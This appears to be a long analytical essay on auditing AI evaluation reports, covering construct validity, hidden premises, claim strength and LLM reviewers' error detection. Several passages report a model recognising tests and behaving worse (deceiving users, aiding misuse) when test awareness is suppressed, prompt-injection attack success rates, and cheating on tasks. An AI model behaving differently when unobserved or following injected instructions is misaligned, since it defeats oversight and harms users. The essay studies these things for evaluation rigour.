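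The experts found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon that the benchmark was supposed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which used terms such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition.

Bean and colleagues later restate the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, although it is a share of the definitions. Benchmarks with contested definitions would be about 37% of the total. An auditor that collected every use of the figure could catch this discrepancy.

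Only 53.4% of the papers included any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and in some cases this was just a suggestion that the benchmark's design better reflected what users want. Many benchmarks also tested something beyond what they were meant to measure. In 21.1% of them, models had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could lose points for bad formatting even if it understood the question.

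For definitions, Bean and colleagues recommend three checks that a language model could probably carry out on an evaluation report:

- Is there a precise definition that someone could turn into a test?
- Does the report say which aspects of the phenomenon it leaves out?
- If the phenomenon has several parts, did the evaluators measure them separately?

An auditor can check whether a test fits a definition by looking at correlations between scores. Scores on tests of the same thing should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. Correlations can reveal a problem even when the definition looks fine. For example, the loss-of-control researchers point out that scores on a situational awareness test correlate moderately with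 scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The situational awareness test may therefore partly measure general ability.

### How well experts agree about validity

The loss-of-control researchers used a scoring rubric that would be a natural starting point for an automated auditor. It covers construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers all the important aspects of the construct) and external validity (whether the results carry over to realistic settings). For each, raters choose one of three scores. On construct validity, the scores mean roughly this:

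| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable | The study defines the construct precisely, distinguishes it from similar ones, and tests or addresses other explanations |
| Proceed with caution | The definition is unclear at the edges, or the test may also measure something else |
| Insufficient | The definition is vague or inconsistent, or the study ignores obvious explanations such as memorisation |

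Three authors independently rated 19 studies. Some studies covered several properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, so the ratings covered 25 combinations of study and property, with 75 scores in total. On construct validity, the final scores were 7 "reasonable", 15 "proceed with caution" and 3 "insufficient".

All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and at least two agreed on all but one. Like Cohen's kappa, the usual measures of agreement among several raters adjust for chance, but they estimate it in different ways. Any two raters agreed 73% of the time on average, which gives these results:

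| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleiss' kappa | 64% | 0.24 |
| Brennan–Prediger kappa | 33% | 0.59 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 18% | 0.67 |

The researchers report the top and bottom results, and the middle one can be calculated from their data. Fleiss' kappa is low because 78.7% of the ratings were "proceed with caution", so raters who chose at random in those proportions would often have agreed. "Agreement" also has several readings, and a report that gave only one of these numbers could make the same raters look unreliable or quite consistent.

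Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. The average Brennan–Prediger kappa across 30 questions was 0.524, close to the 0.59 above, although the questions were different. Experts reading the same paper with the same instructions therefore agree much more often than they would by chance, but far from always.

The loss-of-control figures may be slightly too high. Language models had listed possible validity problems in each study. The raters did their own analysis first, but no strict rule kept them from seeing the lists before they settled their scores.

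Small disagreements can change the verdict. With stricter scoring, five of the eight properties drop from "weakly plausible" to "speculative". Situational awareness is rated "highly implausible" with strict scoring and "weakly plausible" with lenient scoring.

Those labels could easily mislead readers too. The researchers define plausibility by the quality and direction of the evidence and state that it is not a probability. Someone who saw only the headline finding, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", would probably take it to mean "unlikely". An auditor could catch this by comparing the technical definition of "plausible" with its ordinary meaning.

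### Choosing a definition

The right reading of an ambiguous term depends on what the result is for. A company that wants GPT-5.6 Sol to write software should count cheating as failure, because it has no use for a fake solution. Someone studying whether the model could break out of a restricted environment would learn more from the successful exploits.

The wording of a threshold like CB-2 has more serious consequences because it determines how much a model can help with weapons before its developer has to treat it as more dangerous. Choosing the wording therefore means deciding how much risk to accept. A language model can list the cases each version would cover, but it has no authority to accept that risk for the people who would bear it. It can't look up the standard definition either, since experts often don't agree on one.

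Evaluators should ideally choose a definition before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. METR already had its standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have less reason to suspect that it picked the lowest figure for convenience. A script can compare each definition with the one in the developer's previous report and flag any change. It would have flagged the new wording of CB-2 even if Anthropic hadn't printed the old version beside it.

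## Unstated assumptions: finding the premises a conclusion needs

Even when a report defines every term, its conclusion may not follow from its results. Suppose Model M's evaluators had defined "the capability" as solving at least half of all attack tasks of a certain kind. To conclude from Model M's score of about 30% on 40 tasks that it lacks the capability, they would still need to assume, among other things, that one attempt per task was enough to show what it can do, and they never stated that assumption.

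Argument reconstruction is a way to find such premises. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, define it as extracting all the explicit and implicit premises of an argument and arranging them so that they logically imply the conclusion. An auditor can do this in three steps:

1. Write down the conclusion.
2. List the premises that the report states.
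3. If the conclusion doesn't follow, add the weakest premise that would make it follow.

The added premise should be weak because a stronger one would be unfair to the report's writers, who may never have relied on it. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a reconstruction that turns "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "All medicines reduce cold symptoms", which is false and which the argument didn't need.

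A premise can also be too weak to be useful. If the stated premises $P$ and an added premise $A$ together imply the conclusion $C$, then $A$ alone implies "if $P$, then $C$". The weakest premise that completes the argument is therefore always "if $P$, then $C$". For Model M, that would be "if Model M solved 31% of the tasks in one attempt each, it lacks the capability", which only restates the step in question. An auditor needs the weakest premise that someone could check separately, such as "more attempts would not raise Model M's score to half". The evaluators could test that by rerunning the evaluation with more attempts.

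### What a score takes for granted

Michael Kane's argument-based account of validity applies the same idea to test scores. It holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The same test could be valid for comparing two models but not for ruling out a danger.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's account to benchmarks as a four-step process. Researchers define the inference they want to make, specify the conditions that would make it valid, and collect evidence for and against those conditions. If the evidence is weak, they narrow the inference and repeat the steps.

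One case Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly, which led some researchers to ask whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that concluding they are requires ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Evaluators who conclude from failed tests that an AI model lacks a capability face the same problem, since the failures could be due to poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts.

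Jo and Wilson argue that assumptions come in even earlier, because treating a score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators implicitly use classical test theory, which treats an observed score $\phi$ as a true score $\theta$ plus random error $\epsilon$ that averages zero. This is fairly reasonable for people, who make careless mistakes more or less at random. But an AI model's performance also shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the context, so Jo and Wilson add terms for these:

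$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $i$ is the question, $x_i$ its wording, $h$ the settings and $c$ the context. Asking more questions reduces the random error but doesn't remove $g(c)$ if every question has the same context.

The same results would mean something different under other theories of capability. In a cognitive diagnostic model, for example, capability is a set of separate skills, and a task may require all of them or any one of them. Suppose that every attack task requires both finding a weakness in some software and exploiting it. An AI model that was excellent at finding weaknesses but unable to exploit them would score zero, yet it could be very useful to an attacker who already knew how to exploit them. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state and justify their choice of theory, and offer a form for doing so. They don't claim that any one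 theory is correct.

### Sound inferences that do not join up

A report's argument usually has several steps, and each can be sound without the whole being sound. Reynolds writes this as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that there is enough support for inference $C$, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means making inference $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Kane had written that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that we first have to establish that the links form a chain.

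Inferences may not connect at all. In the earlier example, the developer and the law firm could both be right about the model they tested, but the firm's study doesn't build on the developer's benchmark and would be just as good without it. Inferences can also connect and still fail to combine, for instance because they make incompatible assumptions. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework can already account for both problems and claims only to make the connections easier to check.

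Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. The model reproduced 78.8% of them without safeguards and 1.0% with safeguards on. These results show that the model has the skill and that the safeguards block ordinary requests to use it. The conclusion that attackers can't use the skill needs another premise, that they won't find a way around the safeguards.

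### Model M, premise by premise

To reconstruct the passage about Model M, we still define the capability as solving at least half of such tasks, and we assume that the judge passed 12 of the 40 answers.

| Step | Premise to add | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From grades to true score | The judge's mistakes did not lower the score by eight or more tasks | Have experts regrade the answers |
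| From 40 tasks to all such tasks | The 40 tasks are a fair sample | Find out how the evaluators chose them |
| From one attempt to several | More attempts would not raise the score to half | Repeat the test |
| From this set-up to better ones | Better prompts and tools would not do so either | Try some |
| From a test to real use | Model M did not hold back because it suspected a test | Read its reasoning and compare its behaviour in other settings |
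| From no capability to low cyber risk | A model that solves fewer than half of the tasks is of little use to attackers | Ask security experts |
| From low cyber risk to low risk | Model M poses no other serious risk | Look for other tests |

The first two premises are fairly well supported. The mediocre judge in the earlier regrading example wrongly failed only one answer, well short of eight. If the tasks are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 40 runs from about 18% to 45%, so a true rate of 50% is unlikely to produce a result this low by chance alone.

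The inference to low cyber risk looks much weaker, because an attacker who can choose among many targets may be satisfied with a model that succeeds a third of the time. If security experts thought that no reasonable premise could justify it, the auditor should report an unsupported inference instead of an unstated assumption.

### One attempt or many

The premise about attempts is easy to examine with a little probability. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

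$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. A model that fails a task nine times out of ten will therefore probably solve it at least once in ten attempts.

The formula applies to a single task, and putting an average score into it can give a badly wrong answer. Here are three versions of Model M, each of which would solve 12 of the 40 tasks on average with one attempt per task:

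| Chance of solving each task | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 for every task | About 39 (97%) |
| Certain for 10 tasks, 0.1 for 20, zero for 10 | About 23 (58%) |
| Certain for 12 tasks, zero for 28 | 12 (30%) |

If ten attempts are allowed, the first two versions have the capability and the third lacks it. The evaluators can't tell which version they have from one attempt per task, but they could probably tell by rerunning Model M on the tasks it failed.

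Real results can fall between the extremes. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads while coding. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 57.5% of them. If each attempt had an independent 7.03% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, so some must have been much harder than others. A reader who took the single-attempt figure as a persistent attacker's success rate would underestimate that rate by a factor of about eight.

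Whether attackers can retry depends on the attack. Someone trying to crack a stolen file can fail thousands of times without consequences, but a failed break-in may alert the defenders. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of attack is involved can do the arithmetic but can't say how many attempts to allow.

### From alignment tests to real use

The alignment part of the Opus 4.8 system card contains an argument with a premise that is much harder to check. In outline, it goes like this:

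1. In the alignment tests, Opus 4.8 seldom behaved in seriously harmful ways.
2. It does not behave much worse when it has no reason to suspect a test.
3. It will therefore seldom behave in seriously harmful ways in real use.

This conclusion is an important part of Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned actions by its models is "very low". The company discusses the second premise at length and judges it unlikely that awareness of being tested significantly undermined its overall conclusions. An auditor therefore shouldn't report this premise as unstated, but reconstructing the argument is still useful because the evidence on the premise is spread over more than a hundred pages.

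The premise matters because the model can often recognise a test. In the roughly 2,600 sessions of Anthropic's main alignment test, another AI model plays the user and usually also makes up the tool results. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely sessions were to be tests, the model easily told the fully simulated ones from 89 real sessions by Anthropic staff. It had more trouble with test sessions that continued real coding work on an actual computer system. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Opus 4.8 reliably distinguished the institute's tests from real use. Even when the institute made synthetic copies of real tasks, the model told them from the originals with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

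Anthropic is somewhat reassured by the realistic coding sessions, because bad behaviour should show up in them if it were widespread in real use. That seems reasonable for coding, although Anthropic measured test awareness in the model's internal activity only in sessions with simulated tools. About 70% of the simulated coding sessions based on real ones scored higher for signs of test awareness than the median real session, whereas we would expect 50% if the two kinds were indistinguishable.

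The company also tested the premise by suppressing three patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with test awareness, then rerunning 200 of the simulated scenarios. The model talked less about being tested and behaved worse. It cooperated more with misuse, deceived users more often without being asked to, and omitted important facts more often. Self-preservation and power-seeking remained rare. Anthropic tentatively suggests that awareness of a test makes the model modestly more honest and thorough.

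The result is hard to interpret because suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also made behaviour worse, though by less. Suppressing one of these patterns reduced talk of testing about as much as suppressing the relevant ones did. All the interventions also made the model's output worse in general.

A critic of the card argues that the experiment undermines the alignment results on either interpretation. If awareness makes the model more honest, some of the honesty seen in the tests will disappear in use. If the change came from disturbing the model in general, the experiment can't show how much awareness matters. Anthropic replies that although the model increasingly speculates about how graders will assess it, this has not led to more bad behaviour. The critic objects that this reply assumes the tests would have revealed the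 bad behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

The critic's argument defeats the claim that Opus 4.8 acts exactly the same in tests and in use. But the conclusion needs only the weaker premise that the model doesn't act much worse in use, so the size of the difference matters. On the first interpretation, the experiment gives a rough estimate of it. That estimate could be too high, because suppression damaged the model's output, or too low, because the model may have kept some of its awareness. Anthropic describes the overall increase in bad behaviour as "modest" in its risk assessment and "moderate" in the detailed results, where it calls the increases in some categories "particularly large". An automated auditor could flag this difference in wording and request the underlying numbers.

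Running more simulated sessions wouldn't settle the question. In Jo and Wilson's equation, the effect of the model suspecting a test is part of the context term $g(c)$, which doesn't average out when all the sessions contain the same signs of being a test.

Anthropic also monitored most of the model's use inside the company, which included real work and test sessions. The real work is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the premise, but the card doesn't give its share of the monitored use. Anthropic found little seriously concerning behaviour. However, ordinary work seldom gives a model a good opportunity to do great harm, and Anthropic says simulated sessions are its best tool for many high-stakes situations. The premise therefore has some support for everyday use but is unresolved for rare, dangerous situations. An auditor should report these two conclusions separately.

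### How well language models find hidden premises

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models can find the hidden premises in AI evaluation reports, so the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of argument.

Ryu and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs arguments automatically. A language model drafts the premises and conclusion and translates them into formal logic. A program called a SAT solver then checks whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any premise that no proof needs. The language model translates the result back into English, and a judge model checks whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing, and whether any are superfluous. If the draft fails a check, the tool tries again.

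The researchers ran the tool on 3,175 arguments from sources such as debating handbooks and newspaper columns, about half of them written by language models. About 41% of the premises in the reconstructions were implicit, so an auditor that extracted only stated premises would miss a large part of a typical argument.

Language models did worse when they reconstructed arguments without the tool's checks. The premises implied the conclusion in 100% of the reconstructions made with the tool, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 60.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and 80.8% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting. The tool's score is less impressive than it sounds, because adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument pass, and the tool's instructions allow that premise for arguments that aren't strictly deductive.

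Ryu and colleagues also had a judge model compare reconstructions for faithfulness to the original argument. It preferred GPT-5.2's version to the tool's in 48.8% of cases, excluding ties, so it judged the two about equally faithful. An auditor would want to know how many of the hidden premises on an expert's list the tool finds, but neither measure shows this.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 46 tasks involving arguments. In one task, the model must choose which of two premises supports a claim. This is easier than an auditor's job, because an auditor has to think of the right premise. The task belongs to a group of five reasoning tasks on which two DeepSeek-R1 models averaged between 0.23 and 0.29 out of 1 without instructions to think step by step. These models are well behind current ones, and the average mostly reflects other skills, such as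 spotting fallacies.

In four other *ArgBench* tasks, the model has to write the missing premise itself. An automatic measure then scores the answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer. A good premise that the reference writer didn't think of could score badly, even though it might be the one an auditor needs.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, September 2026) is more relevant to current models. It gave models sets of constraints that couldn't all be true and asked for the answer that satisfied the most. With the constraints stated directly, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. The researchers then rewrote the constraints as findings from different laboratories, so treating them as contradictory required the premise that the laboratories had measured comparable things. Claude Opus 5 now often chose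 an answer that fitted fewer findings but was closer to what biologists would expect. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected.

An auditor with the same tendency might accept a system card's conclusion because it sounds right for the field, and never notice the missing premise. The experiment used made-up biology, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for AI evaluations. Still, it suggests listing the premises as a bare, numbered list before asking a model whether the conclusion follows.

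### Deciding which assumptions matter

Every argument has endless assumptions. The conclusion about Model M also depends on nobody having swapped its answers with another model's, on the evaluators having counted to 40 correctly, and on the computer's memory having worked. A language model could easily list a hundred such premises, all necessary but nearly all useless to the reader. The list would still have high precision, because the conclusion needs every premise on it and the report states none of them.

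Restricting the search to a few types of assumption can help. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), a tool for code written by language models, looks for six types, including assumptions about security and data formats. The 180 pieces of code studied contained two to five hidden assumptions per task, 3.8 on average. A programmer reviews the list and can change an assumption, for example by choosing a safer way to store passwords, and the tool rewrites the affected code. A similar list for evaluation reports could include the number of attempts, the quality of the prompts, the accuracy of the judge, the realism of the test and the strength of the safeguards. But an assumption about how attackers behave may leave no trace in a report, whereas a reader can find the choice made in code by inspecting it, because code has to implement one choice or another.

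Another approach is to ask for only the important assumptions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, includes a question for graders about whether an answer's reasoning relies on a "significant" unstated assumption that the materials don't support. This is a sensible question, but it leaves the grader to decide what counts as significant.

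An assumption is important if it is reasonably likely to be false and the conclusion would change without it. An auditor can often work out by itself whether the conclusion would change. For example, it can calculate that the judge would need to have lowered Model M's score by eight tasks, or that ten attempts could raise the score above half.

Estimating how likely an assumption is to be false usually takes knowledge of the field. A security expert would know whether attackers get a second try, and an alignment researcher would have a view on whether suppressing a pattern in a model's internal activity removes its awareness of a test. Language models have some of this knowledge, and a first ranking by a model could save an expert a lot of time. But if the model ranks an important assumption near the bottom, the expert may never reach it. One safeguard is to print the full list and have the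 expert also check a few low-ranked assumptions chosen at random.

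## Unsupported inferences: conclusions stronger than the evidence

Some conclusions are too strong for the evidence even after an auditor has added every reasonable premise. The usual remedy is to weaken the conclusion, so the auditor needs a way to compare the strength of claims.

People can draw very different conclusions from the same score. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system with high accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. Someone could conclude that it answers textbook questions on linear algebra accurately, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim needs far more support, including a definition of expert reasoning and evidence that the benchmark measures it.

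### A ladder of claims

An auditor can place the claims in an evaluation report on a ladder with four rungs. Here it is for Model M, assuming again that the judge passed 12 of the 40 answers and that "the capability" means solving at least half of all attack tasks of a certain kind:

| Rung | Claim about Model M | What the claim needs beyond the rung below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The model did this here | It solved 12 of these 40 tasks in one attempt each | Accurate records and grading |
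| 2. It can do this in such settings | It solves about 30% of similar tasks under the same conditions | Enough tasks, fairly chosen |
| 3. It has or lacks the capability | It could not solve half of such tasks even with better prompts, better tools and more attempts | Serious efforts to raise the score |
| 4. The risk is low | Attackers could do little harm with it | Evidence about attackers, targets, safeguards and other dangers |

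A conclusion is unsupported if it is on a higher rung than the evidence justifies. The passage about Model M moves from the bottom rung to the third at the word "therefore", and reaches the top rung before the end of the sentence. A decision to release the model would be above the top rung, because it also depends on what people value.

It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because failures can have other explanations. Model M's 12 successes show that it can solve some attack tasks, but its 28 failures don't rule out that it could solve half the tasks.

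### Three ways to climb too fast

The most worrying fault in a safety report is treating a failure to find a capability as proof that the model lacks it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, without reasoning, tools or web search, then write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Each restriction may reduce performance only slightly, but the losses can compound. If a test falls short in nine ways and each leaves 90% of the model's performance, only $0.9^9$, or 39%, remains. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that this calculation treats the nine factors as independent, but in practice one can partly make up for another.

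The same example also generalises from a narrow test to a broad class. To find out how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor had a DeepSeek model read 18,565 abstracts of papers that evaluate language models and record whether each conclusion was about the tested model or about language models as a class. They classified a sample of papers themselves, using another language model to help settle disagreements, and used 231 of these papers to correct for the DeepSeek model's mistakes. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts make claims about the whole class.

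The figure shows how often an auditor would have a reason to compare the scope of a claim with the scope of the test. It doesn't show that half of the abstracts are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, and some of the broad claims may be true. System cards usually name the model, so their more likely fault is generalizing from a few dozen tasks to a whole field, such as cybersecurity.

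A third fault is to attribute a result to one cause when several things changed in the comparison. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a model keeps 53% of its performance on a programming benchmark when it has a weaker scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent). They disclose that the comparison also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a reader who cited the 53% as the effect of the scaffold alone would be making this mistake. If Model M scored lower than its predecessor after extra safety training, the evaluators could attribute the drop to the training only if they had kept the tasks, tools and prompts the same and ruled out other changes to the model.

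### Sampling error in 12 out of 40

There is nothing to estimate on the bottom rung, because Model M either solved 12 of the 40 tasks or it didn't. On the next rung, the 40 tasks represent all similar tasks, and another 40 might have produced a different score. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. It contains every rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

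where $\hat p$ is the observed score (0.3) and $n$ is the number of tasks (40). The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much scores vary by chance. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 7.9 percentage points and Model M's score would be 2.5 standard errors too low, so the interval excludes 50%. If the true rate were 40%, the score would be only 1.3 standard errors too low, so the interval includes 40%. Solving for the two ends, with $z = 1.96$, gives

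$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} = 0.318 \pm 0.137$$

or about 18% to 45%.

Sampling error alone therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion if the bar is 50%. If the bar is 40%, the evidence doesn't support the claim that Model M lacks the capability, even though the score is ten points below the bar. At the same 30% score, the evaluators would need about 100 tasks to bring the upper end of the interval just under 40%.

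Even if Model M had failed all 40 tasks, the interval for its success rate would still run from 0% to almost 9%.

Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores. Suppose an older model solved 16 of 40 other tasks of the same kind, or 40%. Model M would seem less dangerous because its score is ten points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 31 points lower to 11 points higher.

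A script can do all of this from the two counts, but it can't tell whether the interval is wide enough. If ten of the 40 tasks involve the same software flaw, they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks, so the interval should be wider.

### Auditors that overgeneralise

Language models have a habit of making conclusions broader, which is a serious weakness in an auditor that is supposed to catch this. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

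- from a statement about a specific group or quantity to one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- from the past tense to the present, which extends a result beyond the people studied;
- from a description to a recommendation.

The odds of such a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were among the worst, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds were higher when the prompt asked for accuracy than when it simply asked for a summary. For full articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

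Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been, since changing "reduced" to "reduces" is often harmless. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, but two studies of 2026 models suggest that the problem persists.

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one case, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. When the prompt asked for an academic analysis, 92% to 100% of each model's answers pointed out specific problems of this kind. When it asked for management advice on the same data, only 7% to 18% did. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share rose to between 73%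 and 100%.

Okumura attributes the drop to the advisory setting, but the academic prompt also asked about causal relationships, and the advisory prompt didn't. That question may have made more difference than the academic tone. (A language model scored the answers, and Okumura checked only 50 of the scores by hand.) Either way, the lesson for an auditor is to ask directly whether the evidence supports a causal claim.

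Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a similar gap between what models write and what they conclude when asked a narrow question. He asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. In 43 cases, the models described an earlier paper as answering the question or coming very close, and 34 of these descriptions overstated what the paper had done. When the models checked each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 overstatements.

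In a larger experiment, Zyskind altered questions from published papers and found that the separate checks rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This is evidence that the model did not do well on the earlier measure simply by rejecting everything.

### Matching each claim with its evidence

These results favour an auditor that checks one claim at a time:

1. Copy each claim from the report word for word, with qualifiers such as "in our tests". Divide any sentence that contains several claims.
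2. Record the claim's rung on the ladder and its scope, including the model, tasks, settings and any comparison.
3. Find the evidence for the claim and quote it.
4. Start a fresh session and ask whether the quoted evidence supports this claim. Ask about the likely faults by name, such as sampling error or a second difference between the things compared.
5. If the answer is no, propose the strongest wording that the evidence allows, and put that wording through step 4.

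The auditor should copy the claim in the first step because a paraphrase could turn "did not solve" into "cannot solve", and the auditor would then be checking a claim the report never made. In the third step, the auditor should look for evidence in the body of the report and not rely on the summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

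Asking for one overall verdict would be quicker, but it could miss the evidence that matters. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) deleted the stated limitations and negative results from 21 papers and had three current models review them. Compared with deleting the same amount of background text, these deletions lowered the papers' average ranking by only 1.1 percentile points for the two GPT models and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Authors therefore don't seem to lose much by admitting limitations, but an overall rating may barely reflect a negative result that decides whether a particular claim has enough support.

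For Model M, the procedure might produce these findings:

| Claim | Finding | Strongest wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "solved 31% of 40 attack tasks" | Impossible number if the evaluators graded each task once as solved or unsolved | "Solved 12 of 40 attack tasks (30%)", if the records confirm it |
| "lacks the capability" | The evidence covers one attempt with one set of tools | "Would probably solve between 18% and 45% of similar tasks under the same conditions", if the tasks are a fair sample |
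| "poses low risk" | No evidence about attackers, safeguards or other dangers | None, so the evaluators should add evidence or delete the claim |

In the last step, a model that writes the new wording freely may overstate the evidence again. Zyskind avoided this by putting the models' separate judgements into a fixed template. With the same papers available to every model, the share of answers that clearly described an unstudied question as unstudied rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgement first raised it only to 63%, because they then described earlier work in a way that made the answer unclear. An auditor could use similar templates, with blanks for the number of tasks, the conditions and the interval.

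### Finding the error that undermines a claim

Researchers have tested the judging step mostly on scientific papers. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error each and asked GPT-4 to check their claims. They collected three answers to each of three prompts and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors, which Liu and Shah considered comparable to human reviewers' results in earlier experiments, but it also raised some false alarms. The six papers in which it missed the error didn't contain a complete proof of the claim, so it would have needed outside knowledge to find the error.

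Liu and Shah also gave GPT-4 ten pairs of abstracts, with one abstract in each pair clearly better than the other. It chose the wrong one in six pairs, once because of bombastic language and once because it favoured a positive result. It noticed when an abstract misinterpreted a result that showed no effect, a mistake that underlies many claims that a capability is absent.

FLAWS is a much larger test of the same kind. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started with 623 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML and had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, plant errors in them independently. Each model worked as follows:

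1. It listed the paper's main claims, choosing ones that evidence could prove false.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined the claim but still fitted the surrounding text.
3. A fresh copy of the model discarded errors that were invalid or too easy.
4. Another fresh copy read the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error, and tried to find it. Xi and colleagues discarded the errors it found.

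The last two steps removed most of the errors, leaving 7% of the 9,154 written by GPT-5 and 39% of the 4,025 written by Gemini. Xi and colleagues then dropped papers they couldn't turn into PDFs and kept one error per paper for each model. This left 713 pairs of a paper and an error, 265 with errors by GPT-5 and 448 with errors by Gemini.

The researchers checked a sample of 118 errors by hand and judged 110 valid. But their discussion of limitations cites only a smaller sample, in which 1 of 58 was invalid. An auditor comparing claims with evidence would suggest citing the larger sample, where 6.8% were invalid rather than 1.7%.

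Five models then searched the altered PDFs. Each could return up to ten excerpts, with the most serious suspected error first, and Xi and colleagues limited the length of the excerpts so that no model could succeed by returning the whole paper. A program compared each excerpt $y$ with each passage $x$ affected by the planted error:

$$S(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are their lengths in words. If both texts have 20 words and 8 of them need replacing, the similarity is 0.6. The program also compared parts of the longer texts. A model succeeded if any excerpt scored above 0.5 or if an LLM judge decided that it matched. This scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

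| Model | Found with 1 guess | With 3 guesses | With 10 guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

With ten guesses, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors that undermined a main claim. That is an achievement, since it had to find a few altered sentences in a whole research paper, but it still missed most of the errors. Its top guess was right only 9% of the time, so it was also poor at deciding which suspicion was most serious.

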